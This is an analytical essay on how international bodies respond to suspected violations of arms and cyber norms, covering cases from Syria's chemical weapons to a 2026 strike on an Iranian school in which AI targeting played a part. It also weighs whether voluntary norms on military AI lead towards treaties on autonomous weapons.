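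The Security Council has the strongest powers, since it can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A vote in April 2024 showed how little the Council can do when one of those five is under suspicion. American officials had said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution affirming the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which already binds Russia, and calling on states not to develop such weapons. The draft named no violator and imposed no penalty. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

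Russia complained that the draft should have covered all weapons in space, but it could have supported the narrower text and kept pressing for a broader ban. The only consequence was that Russia had to defend its vote before the full General Assembly, which has held a debate after every veto since 2022.

### Two cyber cases

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers entered the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems, and tens of thousands stopped working. Viasat later shipped almost 30,000 replacements. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

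The attack was obvious within hours, and Viasat and private security researchers worked out most of the method within weeks. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries did not blame Russia until 10 May, 75 days after the attack, and they did not publish most of their evidence. The EU also invoked the UN framework, saying that Russia had acted against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set.

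The EU's statement of 10 May on the KA-SAT attack did not explain which norm Russia had broken. The norm on critical infrastructure may not apply, because it covers only acts that already violate international law. Ukraine's armed forces used KA-SAT, so Russia could have argued that the network was a lawful target in war, although disabling modems across the rest of Europe would be harder to defend. No institution could decide whether the attack was lawful. The EU said it was considering further steps, but none of the statements issued on 10 May announced a penalty. Western governments had already imposed sweeping sanctions over the invasion, and another sanction for the attack would have made little difference to Moscow.

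The response to a Chinese espionage campaign included sanctions but no judgement on whether China had broken a commitment. A group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies, where it could collect call records and intercept some communications. The campaign became public in 2024 and was still active in 2025. In August 2025 the FBI said that it had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. The same month, agencies from 13 countries named three Chinese companies that they said had supplied China's military and intelligence services. The US Treasury had already sanctioned one of them in January. China denied involvement.

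The agencies' joint advisory was a technical guide for network defenders and did not allege a breach of the UN norms. Alleging one would have been awkward, because the critical infrastructure norm concerns damage and disruption rather than spying, and most governments that can spy on foreign telephone networks do so. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the campaign, to protect a trade truce.

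Investigators can also be fairly sure which country was behind an attack but unsure which of its agencies was responsible. In December 2025 hackers tried to destroy control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant. Polish ministers blamed Russia. Poland's national cyber response team linked the servers involved to a group usually associated with the FSB, Russia's security service, but the Slovak company ESET connected the malware, with medium confidence, to a unit of Russian military intelligence. Either attribution would support a diplomatic protest, but a prosecutor would have to know which one was right.

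### Russia's biological weapons complaint

A procedure for handling violations must also cover accusations that may be false. After invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States replied that the laboratories worked on public health and that it had helped make them safer. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

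Russia used the procedures in the Biological Weapons Convention, obtaining a formal consultative meeting under Article V that was held in Geneva in August and September 2022. The parties had held only one before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft. Delegations in 2022 exchanged documents and questions, but nobody could visit a laboratory on their behalf. They did not agree on whether the United States and Ukraine had answered Russia's charges.

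In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which no state had done before. It proposed a commission made up of the Council's 15 members, so Russia and one of the countries it accused would both have sat on it. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The draft needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto.

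The case stopped before any neutral body had established the facts. Western governments were right to distrust the proposed commission, and Russia had an obvious motive to invent a justification for its war. But a credible inspectorate also helps innocent countries. In this case, it could have visited the laboratories and reported that it found nothing. The convention has no inspectorate, which is partly why Russia could keep repeating the accusation.

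### Syria

Syria has been the hardest test for the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors. It joined the convention in 2013 and handed over the large stockpile it declared, but the chemical attacks continued. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, and that Islamic State had used mustard gas. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate in the Security Council.

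In June 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting to give the organisation its own power to identify attackers in Syria. It then set up the Investigation and Identification Team, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. An existing fact-finding mission would establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, and the new team would identify who.

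According to OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), an OPCW team found reasonable grounds in April 2020 to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped two sarin bombs and a chlorine cylinder on Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored these weapons, declare any others, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions (Oman Observer), to suspend Syria's right to vote, stand for the Council or hold office. Syria's delegate called the allegations fabricated, while the British ambassador called the penalty "a measured response" (Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

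This was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way. It came four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, and L'Orient Today describes it as "largely symbolic". Syria remained a party and was still bound by all its obligations. In November 2023 the members added collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023), which gave the punishment a little more practical effect.

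Neither penalty made Bashar al-Assad's government comply. Inspectors gained access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024 and the new authorities opened the sites. According to Newsday, the OPCW announced in May 2026 that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found. Assad had declared 26 locations, and the organisation believes there were about 100 more. Its inspectors deserve some credit for insisting for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not make him correct it.

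The investigators also kept working on old attacks. In January 2026 the OPCW published the team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026), on a chlorine cylinder that a Syrian helicopter dropped near a hospital in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. It examined corrosion in the cylinder, partly to test whether someone could have staged the scene. For the first time in any of its investigations, it had full access to Syria. The finding came more than nine years after the attack. The team cannot convict anyone or make a final ruling that Syria broke the convention, but it establishes facts for member states and courts to use.

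Syria regained its rights at the OPCW on 9 July 2026 without meeting the original conditions. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, explains how in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure, but in November 2025 the members let the Executive Council decide on the basis of progress. In late June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that the November decision "does not create any precedent for the future".

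The decision was sensible because a government that opens its predecessor's weapons sites should gain something for doing so. Another suspended state may still cite the case when it asks for easier terms, regardless of the text's wording on precedent.

Abdulghany stresses that restoring Syria's vote did not affect criminal liability. Prosecutions have moved slowly. In 2023, French judges issued a warrant for Assad over sarin attacks in 2013. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because Assad was still head of state when the judges issued it. Judges then issued a new warrant, but Assad lives in Russia, which is unlikely to hand him over.

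### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the number at 168. According to Just Security, buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards stood on the same block and were a lawful target.

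#### Facts and attribution

On 11 March *The New York Times* reported that American investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require. The US government has said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

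A UN fact-finding mission issued the fullest outside finding on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a second strike on the city of Lamerd, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, denies responsibility for Lamerd. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ynet, reports that the investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly. Presumably the planners meant to hit that building but had not properly checked what it was.

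The American inquiry could test this, but the Pentagon has been slow to release its findings. According to lawmakers cited by KEYT, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held on to it. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing pressure from Congress. A Senate committee voted to limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released the findings, according to Amnesty International USA. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October.

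#### The role of AI

How much AI contributed is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets to officers. It also used Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told *The New York Times*, however, that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

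A single team checking a thousand targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams sharing the work would have had nearly half an hour for each, so the number of targets alone does not prove that the checks were rushed.

News organisations have published four accounts of what went wrong, mostly from anonymous sources:

- Bloomberg's sources said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, Maven recommended it as a target, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They added that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).
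- Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more probable (Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*).
- CNN's sources said senior officers had ignored repeated warnings, built into the targeting platform, to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).
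- The *Los Angeles Times* reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not share data.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. All of them involve old or missed information, and they differ mainly in how much they blame Maven and the people using it. A planner working by hand from the same records might also have chosen the school, but Maven could have made the error more likely by producing the list so quickly that officers stopped asking where each entry came from. Wan and colleagues treat stale data in Maven as the likely cause, which is plausible but more definite than the evidence allows. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but even if he is right, it is unclear how far that person relied on Maven.

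Maven's records could probably settle much of this dispute, but it will probably last as long as the Pentagon keeps them secret.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have already made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases. These improvements are useful, and the American-led Political Declaration calls for this kind of learning. But other armies that use similar software can learn little from them without knowing what the inquiry found.

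#### Who could have judged the case

No institution was responsible for judging whether the Minab strike complied with a norm on military AI. The closest norm is in the Political Declaration, whose endorsers promise to train staff not to rely too heavily on automated advice. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the United States may have fallen short of a promise it wrote, but the declaration has no complaints procedure. The United States did not endorse the REAIM text adopted in A Coruña a few weeks before the strike, and that text leaves investigations to each state anyway. The CCW elements came six months later and would not apply to Maven because they cover only autonomous weapons.

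The Human Rights Council created the UN mission in 2022 for another purpose, to investigate abuses in Iran, and the UN Human Rights Council (2026) later asked it to look into the repression of protests that began in December 2025. The mission judged the Minab strike under the laws of war, which is the more important test for the victims. It did so without help from the US government, which had not answered its requests for information and meetings. Its findings are not binding. If the same strike had happened in a country without such a mission, there might have been no outside investigation.

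Courts are unlikely to punish violations. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for the period of the war, but that would also expose its own officials to prosecution, and the UN mission accuses them of crimes against humanity. The United States can veto any referral by the Security Council. That leaves American military courts and Congress, which have the legal power to see the evidence but depend on the Pentagon to provide it.

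### Whether public blame deters

Some diplomats and scholars think public attribution is worthwhile even when no penalty follows. Martha Finnemore and the lawyer Duncan Hollis argued in a 2020 article, *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, that accusations also help build norms, because accusers have to state what conduct they reject and other governments then agree or object. If everyone stayed silent about an attack like the one on Viasat, states might come to see such attacks as normal. Exposing an attack method also lets companies block it.

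The best evidence that blaming a state can change its behaviour comes from a case in which the accuser was also preparing penalties. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions. That September, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal commercial secrets by hacking. In 2016 the security company FireEye found that break-ins by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen steeply. But the decline had started more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought a reorganisation of China's armed forces was partly responsible.

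Sceptics think that blaming a violator without penalising it does harm, because every other government sees the violator go unpunished. Russia's conduct after May 2022 supports them. In December 2023 hackers crippled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million customers, and Ukraine's security service blamed Russian military intelligence. But Russia was fighting a war and already under heavy sanctions, so it had less to lose than almost any other state. Its case cannot show how a country with more to lose would react to being blamed.

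The evidence from Syria is also ambiguous. The United States, France and the United Kingdom bombed Syrian chemical facilities in April 2018 after an attack in Douma, and the OPCW team has attributed no later attack to the government. The strikes may have deterred Assad where diplomacy had failed, but he had also recaptured many of the areas where his forces had used gas, so he had less reason to use it. The strikes had no Security Council approval, and many lawyers considered them illegal, which makes them a poor model for enforcing rules.

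On balance, the sceptics have the better argument about deterrence. Even the certainty of exposure will not deter a violator that expects to gain more than it loses. Their claim that blame without consequences destroys norms is weaker. Assad's chemical attacks did not lead other governments to defend chemical warfare, and his own government kept denying that it had used chemical weapons, which suggests it still thought an admission would hurt it.

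The accuser's identity also matters. Russia could dismiss the Viasat statements as the work of its enemies. The findings on Ltamenah were harder to dismiss because they came from an international body with published methods, and 87 countries were willing to act on them. Cyber operations and military AI have no comparable body, so accusations usually come from rivals of the accused or from the victims.

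Governments can also prepare penalties in advance. Since 2019 the EU has had a legal framework for freezing the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks and banning individuals from travelling to its member states. But every member state must agree to each new name on the sanctions list, so a single government can block a listing.

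## Whether voluntary norms lead towards disarmament or away from it

An army can follow every norm on the responsible use of AI and still own more AI weapons each year. Suppose it has 1,000 autonomous drones, and its lawyers review the design, its engineers test the software and its officers keep full records. If it buys another 99,000 drones and treats them the same way, it still complies fully. Norms like these govern how states use weapons, not how many they own, so governments could improve their conduct for years without reducing their arsenals.

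The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and the Soviet Union and the United States went on to build stockpiles of roughly 40,000 and 28,000 tonnes. Disarmament did follow, but states did not agree to destroy such stockpiles until 1993, 68 years after the Protocol. The ban on use probably helped to keep gas off most battlefields in the meantime. The Protocol was also a binding treaty, which makes it stronger than the norms on military AI.

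### How norms could hold disarmament back

Work on voluntary norms could divert diplomats from negotiating a treaty, though so far it seems to take only a modest amount of their time. In 2026 the REAIM summit took two days and the UN's informal exchanges on military AI took three, while the CCW's expert group and review conference met for about three weeks. The extra meetings are hardest on small foreign ministries, which may have one person to cover all of these forums.

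The evidence of a shift in attention is better. According to Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), participants in several sessions at the Seoul summit stressed the need to "move away from" the debate on lethal autonomous weapons and look at strategic security and particular uses of AI. They had a good reason, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover targeting software such as Lavender or Maven. But autonomous weapons were also the only military use of AI on which many governments were already asking for binding rules.

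Norms could also make a weapon more acceptable. A guide to using autonomous weapons responsibly implies that a responsible way exists, which is partly why WILPF rejects regulation of military AI altogether. A defence ministry can tell its parliament that a new system meets international standards, and the manufacturer can make the same claim in its marketing.

Regulating a weapon does not always prevent a later ban. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Campaigners treated the weak result as proof that regulation had failed, and 122 states signed a ban 19 months later.

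A rule that covers too little can do harm, because the weapons it leaves out may then look permitted. Austria raised this concern when CCW delegates were debating how to define an autonomous weapon. It warned that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

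Spreading work over too many forums is a further risk. In submissions to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, states warned that processes outside the UN could fragment the governance of military AI. The UN also has several processes of its own. In December 2024 the General Assembly arranged consultations on autonomous weapons in New York (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*), although the CCW was already discussing them in Geneva. A government that dislikes a proposal in one forum can say that it belongs in another.

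Some observers blamed the UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI for the lower support at the 2026 REAIM summit. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, calls this explanation misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolutions to take REAIM's ideas to more states. A second forum can also be useful when one state is blocking the first.

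### How norms could help

Norms can give later negotiators a shared text. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the CCW expert group was working on a non-binding text that "could pave the way for future negotiations" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The group adopted the text's elements by consensus in September, so Russia and the United States accepted them too. A treaty conference could start from those elements without having to reargue every term.

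A shared text can also help a coalition form. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August over 70 states, including some outside the CCW, were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. That position is more specific than general support for a treaty, although the group then removed several provisions that some of those states wanted.

The third benefit is a record of practice. If armies test and review their AI weapons for years and publish something about it, negotiators can learn which measures work. Practice can also become customary law, but only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Türkiye tried to rule this out in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it denied that the text created new obligations and said that the group's work should not "serve as a step towards" a legally binding instrument. A state can therefore join a consensus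 on norms and still oppose the treaty that others hope will follow.

Some experts think voluntary measures may work better than a treaty. In the Carnegie Council article, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, draws on drone warfare to argue that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may restrain armies more effectively in practice. American drone policy also shows how easily a government can change such rules. In 2013 President Obama required near certainty that a drone strike outside active war zones would not kill civilians, and in 2017 President Trump replaced his policy with a looser one.

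### What the sponsors say

The sponsors of voluntary norms deny that these norms compete with disarmament. REAIM describes its work as complementing parallel initiatives. The UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters likewise wants confidence-building measures to complement existing frameworks, not replace them.

These assurances describe what the sponsors intend, but they do not specify where the process should end. When the Netherlands introduced the 2025 resolution on military AI, its delegate told the First Committee, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to the United Nations transcript. The statement was honest and may have helped to attract the 63 states that had already agreed to co-sponsor the text, but without a fixed endpoint nobody can say that the process is behind schedule.

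REAIM's own expert commission made five core recommendations, including a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also proposed a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts to help states build their capacity. RSIS found that the Pathways to Action omitted all three.

### Support for norms on military AI

Support for the REAIM texts has fallen. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's Call to Action in 2023. In 2024, 61 endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul, about two-thirds of the more than 90 countries that sent delegates. When the 2026 summit closed, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed the Pathways to Action, and RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, just under half. The United States endorsed the first two texts but not the third, and China endorsed only the first.

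At the Seoul summit, Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR defended slow progress, warning that "going too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. The next summit's text was voluntary and required nothing that outsiders could check, yet fewer countries endorsed it. RSIS points to the summit's long delay, worsening relations between China and the United States, and tension between the United States and Europe. If that explanation is right, weakening the text further would have done little to regain the lost endorsements.

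Far more governments vote for General Assembly resolutions than endorse REAIM texts, partly because every UN member can vote in the Assembly and partly because voting for more talks commits them to very little. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted its resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. It adopted another on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

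The First Committee's votes on autonomous weapons have changed little. It approved the first resolution in 2023 by 164 to 5, according to the United Nations, and the second in 2024 by 161 to 3, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2025 the vote was 156 to 5, with the United States joining the opponents. In October 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported a small recovery in support.

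A flat count of supporting states does not necessarily mean failure, because support started near its ceiling and the resolutions have become slightly more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked for a report on states' views. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

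Support falls when a text comes closer to weapons that powerful states value. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that on the same day in November 2025, the First Committee approved the general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5 and another on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. When the full Assembly voted on the nuclear text, every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

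### The CCW decision of November 2026

The CCW's review conference, held in Geneva that November, was the best chance yet to move from a voluntary text to negotiations on binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting talks on a protocol. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A dozen states backed a one-year deadline.

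Løvold followed the changes to the proposal during the week.

| Stage | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Original proposal | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
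| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates said informally that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority kept making concessions in the hope of an agreement, and the final wording contained neither term. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any state can block the result.

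The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. Since 2023 the group's task had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), and it must now draft the instrument itself. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Humanitarian disarmament means limiting or banning weapons because of the harm they do to people. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, thought states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

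Fihn's description seems more accurate. States took three years to move from elements to an instrument, and they have still not decided whether it will be binding. In September, treaty supporters also gave up clauses on stockpiling and traceability to reach consensus, but two months later they still had no negotiations. They do have a text that every party has accepted, and they are free to take it to another forum and restore the clauses.

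At the conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. But it had not endorsed the latest REAIM text, and it had voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI. It mainly promotes voluntary texts that it drafted itself, such as the Political Declaration. Treaty supporters who settle for voluntary norms therefore cannot assume that the United States will adopt them.

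### How states banned landmines and cluster munitions

Two groups of states have gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon, and both bans led to disarmament. The first ban covered anti-personnel landmines. After CCW negotiations produced a weak result in May 1996, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa. When the meeting ended in October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a ban by December 1997. They met the deadline. The United States joined the final negotiations and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but left when the other states refused.

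The second ban covered cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets and shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode and kill civilians later. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started what became known as the Oslo Process:

1. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo pledged to conclude a ban by the end of 2008.
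2. Further conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington worked on the text and brought in more countries.
3. Governments that wanted full rights at the final negotiations first had to endorse a declaration supporting the goal.
4. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December.

Wan and colleagues identify four differences between the cluster munitions negotiations and the CCW: states agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included civil society groups. The Dublin conference adopted the treaty without a vote, but because a vote was possible, no government could veto it. Britain had wanted to keep two types of cluster munition but gave them up in the last days of the conference.

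The sponsors still made compromises. The treaty exempts some weapons with a few larger submunitions that find their own targets and can destroy or deactivate themselves. It also lets members fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions, which made it easier for NATO countries to join.

By the end of 2023, parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million submunitions. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Neither treaty has a standing inspectorate like the OPCW. Members report to one another every year, and campaigners and journalists look for violations.

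The international bans on landmines and cluster munitions began with voluntary national measures. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and Belgium banned landmines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006. These measures gave campaigners examples to cite and, unlike most norms on military AI, removed weapons from sale or use.

After the cluster munitions ban, parties to the CCW tried to agree on a weaker rule for countries that had stayed out. A draft protocol in 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones, at least for a time. The United States said the draft would require it to give up more than two million cluster munitions. About 50 countries rejected the draft because it would have made a weapon they had just banned look acceptable again. Their rejection protected the stricter standard, but countries outside the ban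 remained free to keep their older weapons.

An Oslo-style process on autonomous weapons would involve destroying fewer existing weapons. According to activists cited by ABC News, armies have used drones that can strike independently in a few conflict zones, but not yet widely. A treaty would therefore mostly stop countries from building up stocks. That may be easier than persuading them to scrap weapons they own, but limited use also leaves campaigners with fewer victims to point to, and landmine survivors were central to the earlier campaigns.

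### Whether the bans restrain countries outside them

Wan and colleagues argue that the cluster munitions treaty has imposed "real reputational costs" on users, including countries that never joined. They count 111 signatories, but 108 states signed, and 111 is closer to the number of full parties. Some of what non-members did after 2008 supports their argument. The United States used cluster munitions heavily in Iraq in 2003, but is known to have used them only once in the next two decades, in Yemen in 2009. About three weeks after the Dublin conference adopted the treaty, the Pentagon decided to stop using its least reliable types after 2018. The last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would end production, citing the political difficulty of getting exports approved. Saudi Arabia admitted that year that its coalition had dropped British-made cluster bombs in Yemen,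 and said it would stop using them.

Stigma explains only part of this restraint. The United States was mostly fighting insurgents in those years, and cluster munitions are more useful against large armies. The Pentagon had also long worried that unexploded submunitions endangered its own troops.

Evidence since then supports the claim less well. In 2017 the Pentagon dropped its deadline because it did not have enough replacements. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. In 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine large numbers of them. It felt it had to justify this, and obtained written assurances that Ukraine would avoid cities and record where it fired them. Britain, Canada and Spain objected but kept working closely with the United States and Ukraine. The reputational damage was real but far too small to outweigh Ukraine's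 shortage of artillery shells.

Even members of treaties banning weapons have begun to leave them. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

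The five countries gave six months' notice before leaving, so they evidently still cared about obeying the law, but they were less worried about the stigma of owning landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had also abstained in the Assembly's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, along with Ukraine and Romania. These countries might be among the hardest in Europe to bring into a new treaty, because they expect to need every kind of weapon Russia has.

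Stigma seems to influence what countries buy and export in peacetime more than what they fire in a war for survival. This could still matter a good deal for autonomous weapons. If most countries refused to buy drones that hunt people, manufacturers would have a smaller market and might develop fewer of them. Once a large war began, stigma would probably do little to stop an army that already had such drones from using them.

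### Norms that have not led to treaties

Other voluntary commitments have lasted for years without becoming binding. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, launched in 2002, states agree to show restraint in developing ballistic missiles, report each year on their missile policies and give notice before launches. Membership has grown from 93 states to about 145, but no treaty has followed, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan remain outside. The launch notices can still stop a government from mistaking a test for an attack, although they do not reduce the number of missiles.

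The UN's 2015 voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace have not produced a treaty on the subject. The UN adopted a convention on cybercrime in 2024, but it deals with criminals. Russia has long called for a binding treaty on state behaviour in cyberspace, while the United States and its allies have preferred voluntary norms. Yet Russia resists binding rules on autonomous weapons, so governments evidently choose between binding and voluntary rules according to what they expect to gain.

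Outer space provides examples on both sides. In 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding four years later. Both superpowers wanted the rule and neither had such weapons in orbit, so they gave up little by accepting it. More recent proposals have stalled. In December 2025 the Assembly supported voluntary transparency measures in space by 173 votes to 3, according to the United Nations, but a pledge not to be the first to place weapons there passed by only 123 to 52. The United States has objected to that pledge for years, partly because nobody can verify it.

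### What these cases can show about cause

States may choose voluntary norms because they already know that a treaty is out of reach. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns demanded a ban and got one, while the missile code and cyber norms led to no treaty, but this difference does not show that voluntary norms prevent treaties.

An invented example shows how misleading it can be to compare treaty rates between cases that start with voluntary norms and cases that go straight to treaty talks. Suppose states face 100 weapons problems, 50 easier and 50 harder. With or without norms, they have a 60% chance of concluding a treaty within ten years in each easier case and a 10% chance in each harder one. They start with norms in 10 of the easier cases and 40 of the harder ones, and go straight to treaty talks in the rest. On average, they would conclude treaties in 20% of the cases that started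 with norms and 50% of the others, even though norms had no effect.

- Starting with norms produces 10 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1 = 10 treaties in 50 cases, or 20%.
- Going straight to treaty talks produces 40 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 25 treaties in 50 cases, or 50%.

Norms appear to cut the chance of a treaty by more than half, even though they have no effect at all.

This explanation fits missiles and cyber operations fairly well, because few states would give up either unless their rivals did too. It fits landmines and cluster munitions less well. Major powers opposed both bans, so a diplomat in 1996 or 2006 might well have called both hopeless. The sponsors succeeded because they went ahead without the major powers, and because many countries thought they could defend themselves without these weapons whatever their neighbours did. Finland and Poland have since changed their minds about landmines.

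Following the same governments over time would give better evidence. If countries that endorse REAIM texts later put less effort into a treaty than similar countries that do not endorse them, that would strengthen the claim that voluntary norms divert effort from a treaty. So far, the main sponsors of the norms and of the treaty proposal are different countries, which counts somewhat against that claim. The Netherlands and South Korea lead on voluntary norms for military AI, while Austria, Brazil and their partners lead on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

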